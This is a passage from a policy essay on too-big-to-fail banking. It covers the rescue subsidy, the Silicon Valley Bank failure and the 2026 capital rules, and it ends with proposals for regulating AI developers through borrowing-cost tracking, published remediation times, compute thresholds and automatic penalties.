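| Interest they would need with no hope of rescue | 0.5% | 0.5% |
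| **Subsidy** | **0.475%** | **0.435%** |

The extra interest in the second row rises by 160 percent, close to the 170 percent that Berndt and her co-authors found. But the subsidy falls by only about 8 percent, and would still save the bank $4.35 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt. If the bank's chance of failing also rose from 1 to 1.1 percent, the subsidy would return to its original level. This may partly explain why the Financial Stability Board found that the subsidy had not fallen below its pre-crisis level.

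The exact percentages depend heavily on the model. *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020), which summarizes an earlier draft, reports that the chance of a rescue fell from 65 percent to about 20 percent. The chance of no rescue more than doubled in both versions, so that finding looks more reliable than any single percentage. Debt prices are probably a better measure of how much more lenders expect to lose than of how likely a rescue is.

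It is also unclear how much of the change the reforms caused. Duffie attributes some of it to the government's decision to let Lehman fail, which showed lenders, before any new rule existed, that the government might not rescue a large bank. The data end in 2022, as Berndt told the Australian National University, so they don't reflect what lenders learned from the bank failures of 2023.

### Whether large banks became safer

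Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, asked whether investors thought large banks had become less likely to fail. (Summers is the former Treasury official who telephoned Born in 1998.)

The six largest American banks had raised their capital from an average of 8.4 percent of risk-weighted assets before the crisis to 13.3 percent after it. A bank with more capital loses a smaller fraction of it when its assets fall in value, so its share price should swing less. Sarin and Summers calculated that a standard measure of these swings should have dropped from 24.7 to 15.6, but in 2015 it was 20.7. The cost of insuring the banks' debt had roughly tripled, from 32 to 94 basis points. Option prices implied a 4.6 percent chance that a bank's shares would lose more than half their value over the next year, up from 3.6 percent before the crisis.

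Sarin and Summers thought banks looked riskier mainly because investors expected lower profits from them. Suppose two banks each have capital of 10 in their accounts, but investors value one at 20 and the other at 8. Regulators would treat them alike, although the first could raise new money far more easily after a loss. Sarin and Summers suspected that banks would have looked even riskier without the capital rules, and didn't conclude that the rules were a mistake.

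Part of this drop in value may have happened because the reforms worked. In a 2020 summary, Duffie estimated that being able to borrow cheaply because lenders expected a rescue had accounted for about 31 percent of the large American banks' market value before the crisis. A reform that removed some of that subsidy would lower the banks' value and so make them look more fragile in Sarin and Summers's analysis.

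Sarin and Summers's results conflict with the Financial Stability Board's finding that banks' default risk fell, but they used different baselines. The Board mostly compared the reform years with 2009–11, while Sarin and Summers compared them with 2002–07, when investors charged almost nothing to insure against the default of banks that would soon need rescuing. Their results conflict less with those of Berndt and her co-authors, who measured what lenders expect to happen *if* a bank fails. Lenders seem less sure of a rescue than they were in 2007, though they still think one is likely. The evidence that large banks have become less likely to need a rescue is weaker, at least judging by market prices.

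### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but it relaxed many of its rules for those banks too. Prices had risen about 15 percent since 2010, which would have justified raising the threshold only to about $58 billion, so most of the increase came from Congress changing its view of which banks were dangerous.

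Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled in two years, to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, so most of its depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

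Supervisors had noticed many of SVB's problems. In 2021 they criticised its preparations for a run, and in 2022 they criticised its management. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough about the weaknesses they found.

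On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the government used the systemic-risk exception in the 1991 law to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, including those with balances above the insured limit. It did not protect shareholders. The FDIC charged the cost of covering the uninsured depositors, about $16 billion, to other banks, mostly large ones.

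Neither bank was on the G-SIB list. The government had just shown that it might protect large depositors at a bank that Congress no longer considered important enough for automatic strict supervision. Studies of the six largest banks can't detect that kind of guarantee.

According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve put some of the blame for SVB's failure on how the Fed had changed its rules and supervision in response to the 2018 law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* instead blamed inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises. But rising rates hurt almost every bank, and very few failed. Under the older rules, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the cash and easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. That shortfall would have given supervisors a clear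 reason to step in earlier, though filling it wouldn't have stopped a run of $42 billion in a day.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors seem to have acted slowly because they misjudged the danger and because the Fed had become less assertive in general. The case is therefore poor evidence that size makes supervisors timid. A rule that removes the fear of a large firm's collapse wouldn't prevent this kind of delay.

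People still disagree about why SVB failed. In 2026 the Fed's Michelle Bowman hired a consulting firm to review the collapse again. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that she called it a failure of both supervision and bank management. A February letter to Bowman, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), suggested that the new review might be meant to shift blame away from deregulation.

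### The capital package of March 2026

In March 2026 American regulators proposed new capital rules for banks of every size. KPMG (2026) took these estimates of the effect on required common equity from a Federal Reserve memo, which also counts the stress-test changes:

| Change | Largest banks | Other large banks | Smaller banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ways of measuring risk | +1.4% | −6.1% | −7.8% |
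| G-SIB surcharge | −3.8% | | |
| Counting unrealised losses on certain bonds | | +3.1% | |
| Stress tests | −2.4% | −2.2% | |
| **Total** | **−4.8%** | **−5.2%** | **−7.8%** |

These are percentages of the existing requirement, not of a bank's assets. A large bank that needs $189 billion of common equity would need about $9 billion less. That would undo only a small part of the increase since 2008, when large banks had less than half as much common equity for their size as they do now.

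The package includes some tightening as well as loosening. SVB had been allowed to leave unrealised bond losses out of its capital, and the proposal would phase out that option for other large banks over five years.

The regulators argue that the older rules often required more capital than the risk justified, partly because they counted the same risk twice. In their view, the excess did more harm than good because it added little safety and discouraged banks from making ordinary loans. Double counting is a good reason to change a rule, but the claim about lending is harder to establish. In 2020 the Financial Stability Board found that lending as a share of assets had followed a similar path at G-SIBs and other banks, even though G-SIBs faced the biggest increases in capital requirements. It also pointed out that losing a subsidy is a cost to the bank but not to society.

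The package and the FSOC proposal to make designation a last resort fit Coffee's prediction that rules weaken once public anger fades. But requirements remain far above those of 2007, so they have fallen much more slowly than they rose.

### What an AI regime would need

The Financial Stability Board never had reliable evidence of what conditions were like before the reforms. A government that plans to regulate AI developers could avoid this problem by collecting such evidence before its rules take effect.

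A regulator could track whether lenders expect a rescue by comparing each developer's borrowing costs with those of equally rated companies, and by asking rating agencies to publish grades with and without government support. For banks, these measures have been fairly good at showing whether the subsidy was growing or shrinking, but poor at estimating its size. They would work only for developers with enough publicly traded debt, so a regulator could require the largest developers to issue some long-term bonds whose holders would take losses if the developer failed. The Board found that investors demand more interest on bank bonds of this kind, especially from riskier banks.

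A regulator could publish how long developers take to fix each serious problem its examiners find. This would help outsiders judge whether officials were willing to switch off a dangerous model, which they couldn't learn from bond prices. If small developers typically took 40 days and the largest took 120, outsiders could ask whether the regulator was being lenient or the large developers' problems were harder to fix. Bank regulators don't publish such figures for each bank, so depositors couldn't see the 31 warnings Silicon Valley Bank had received.

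Thresholds need a rule for updating them, or legislators will eventually replace them under pressure. The best example from banking is the Basel score, which adjusts every year because it measures each bank's share of a worldwide total. The March 2026 proposals would also adjust 11 dollar thresholds for inflation every two years, but it is too early to know whether that will hold off larger changes.

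With AI, the threshold could need to move up or down, depending on its purpose. If the computing needed for the same abilities halves each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models would have to fall at that rate, while one meant to cover only the leading developers would have to rise with the size of their largest models. A law that didn't specify its purpose would let the regulator pick whichever change was easier.

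Scheduled reviews have a mixed record for banks. The Financial Stability Board published its methods, asked for comments and consulted outside academics, but it was judging standards it had helped to write. The Fed promised in 2015 to re-examine its surcharge periodically, but it didn't propose to adjust method 2's fixed numbers for economic growth until 2026. An AI law could set a date for the first review, perhaps two years after it takes effect, and assign it to a body that neither writes nor enforces the rules. The rules should stay in force until the review is finished, so that a delay doesn't help anyone who wants to end them.

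Automatic penalties have worked best. A bank whose capital falls below its buffer has to limit its dividends without any new decision by a regulator or Congress, and large banks usually stay well above that level. But the penalty depends on how capital is measured. SVB's reported capital looked adequate until the week it failed, and Sarin and Summers list several firms that regulators considered well capitalised just before they collapsed in 2008.

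AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, so the trigger could be a serious weakness left unfixed for 90 days. The developer would then lose the right to release a more capable model until it fixed the weakness. The regulator could grant an exception, but would have to publish it with reasons. Lenient officials could still call a serious weakness minor, so somebody independent would need to check a sample of their decisions.
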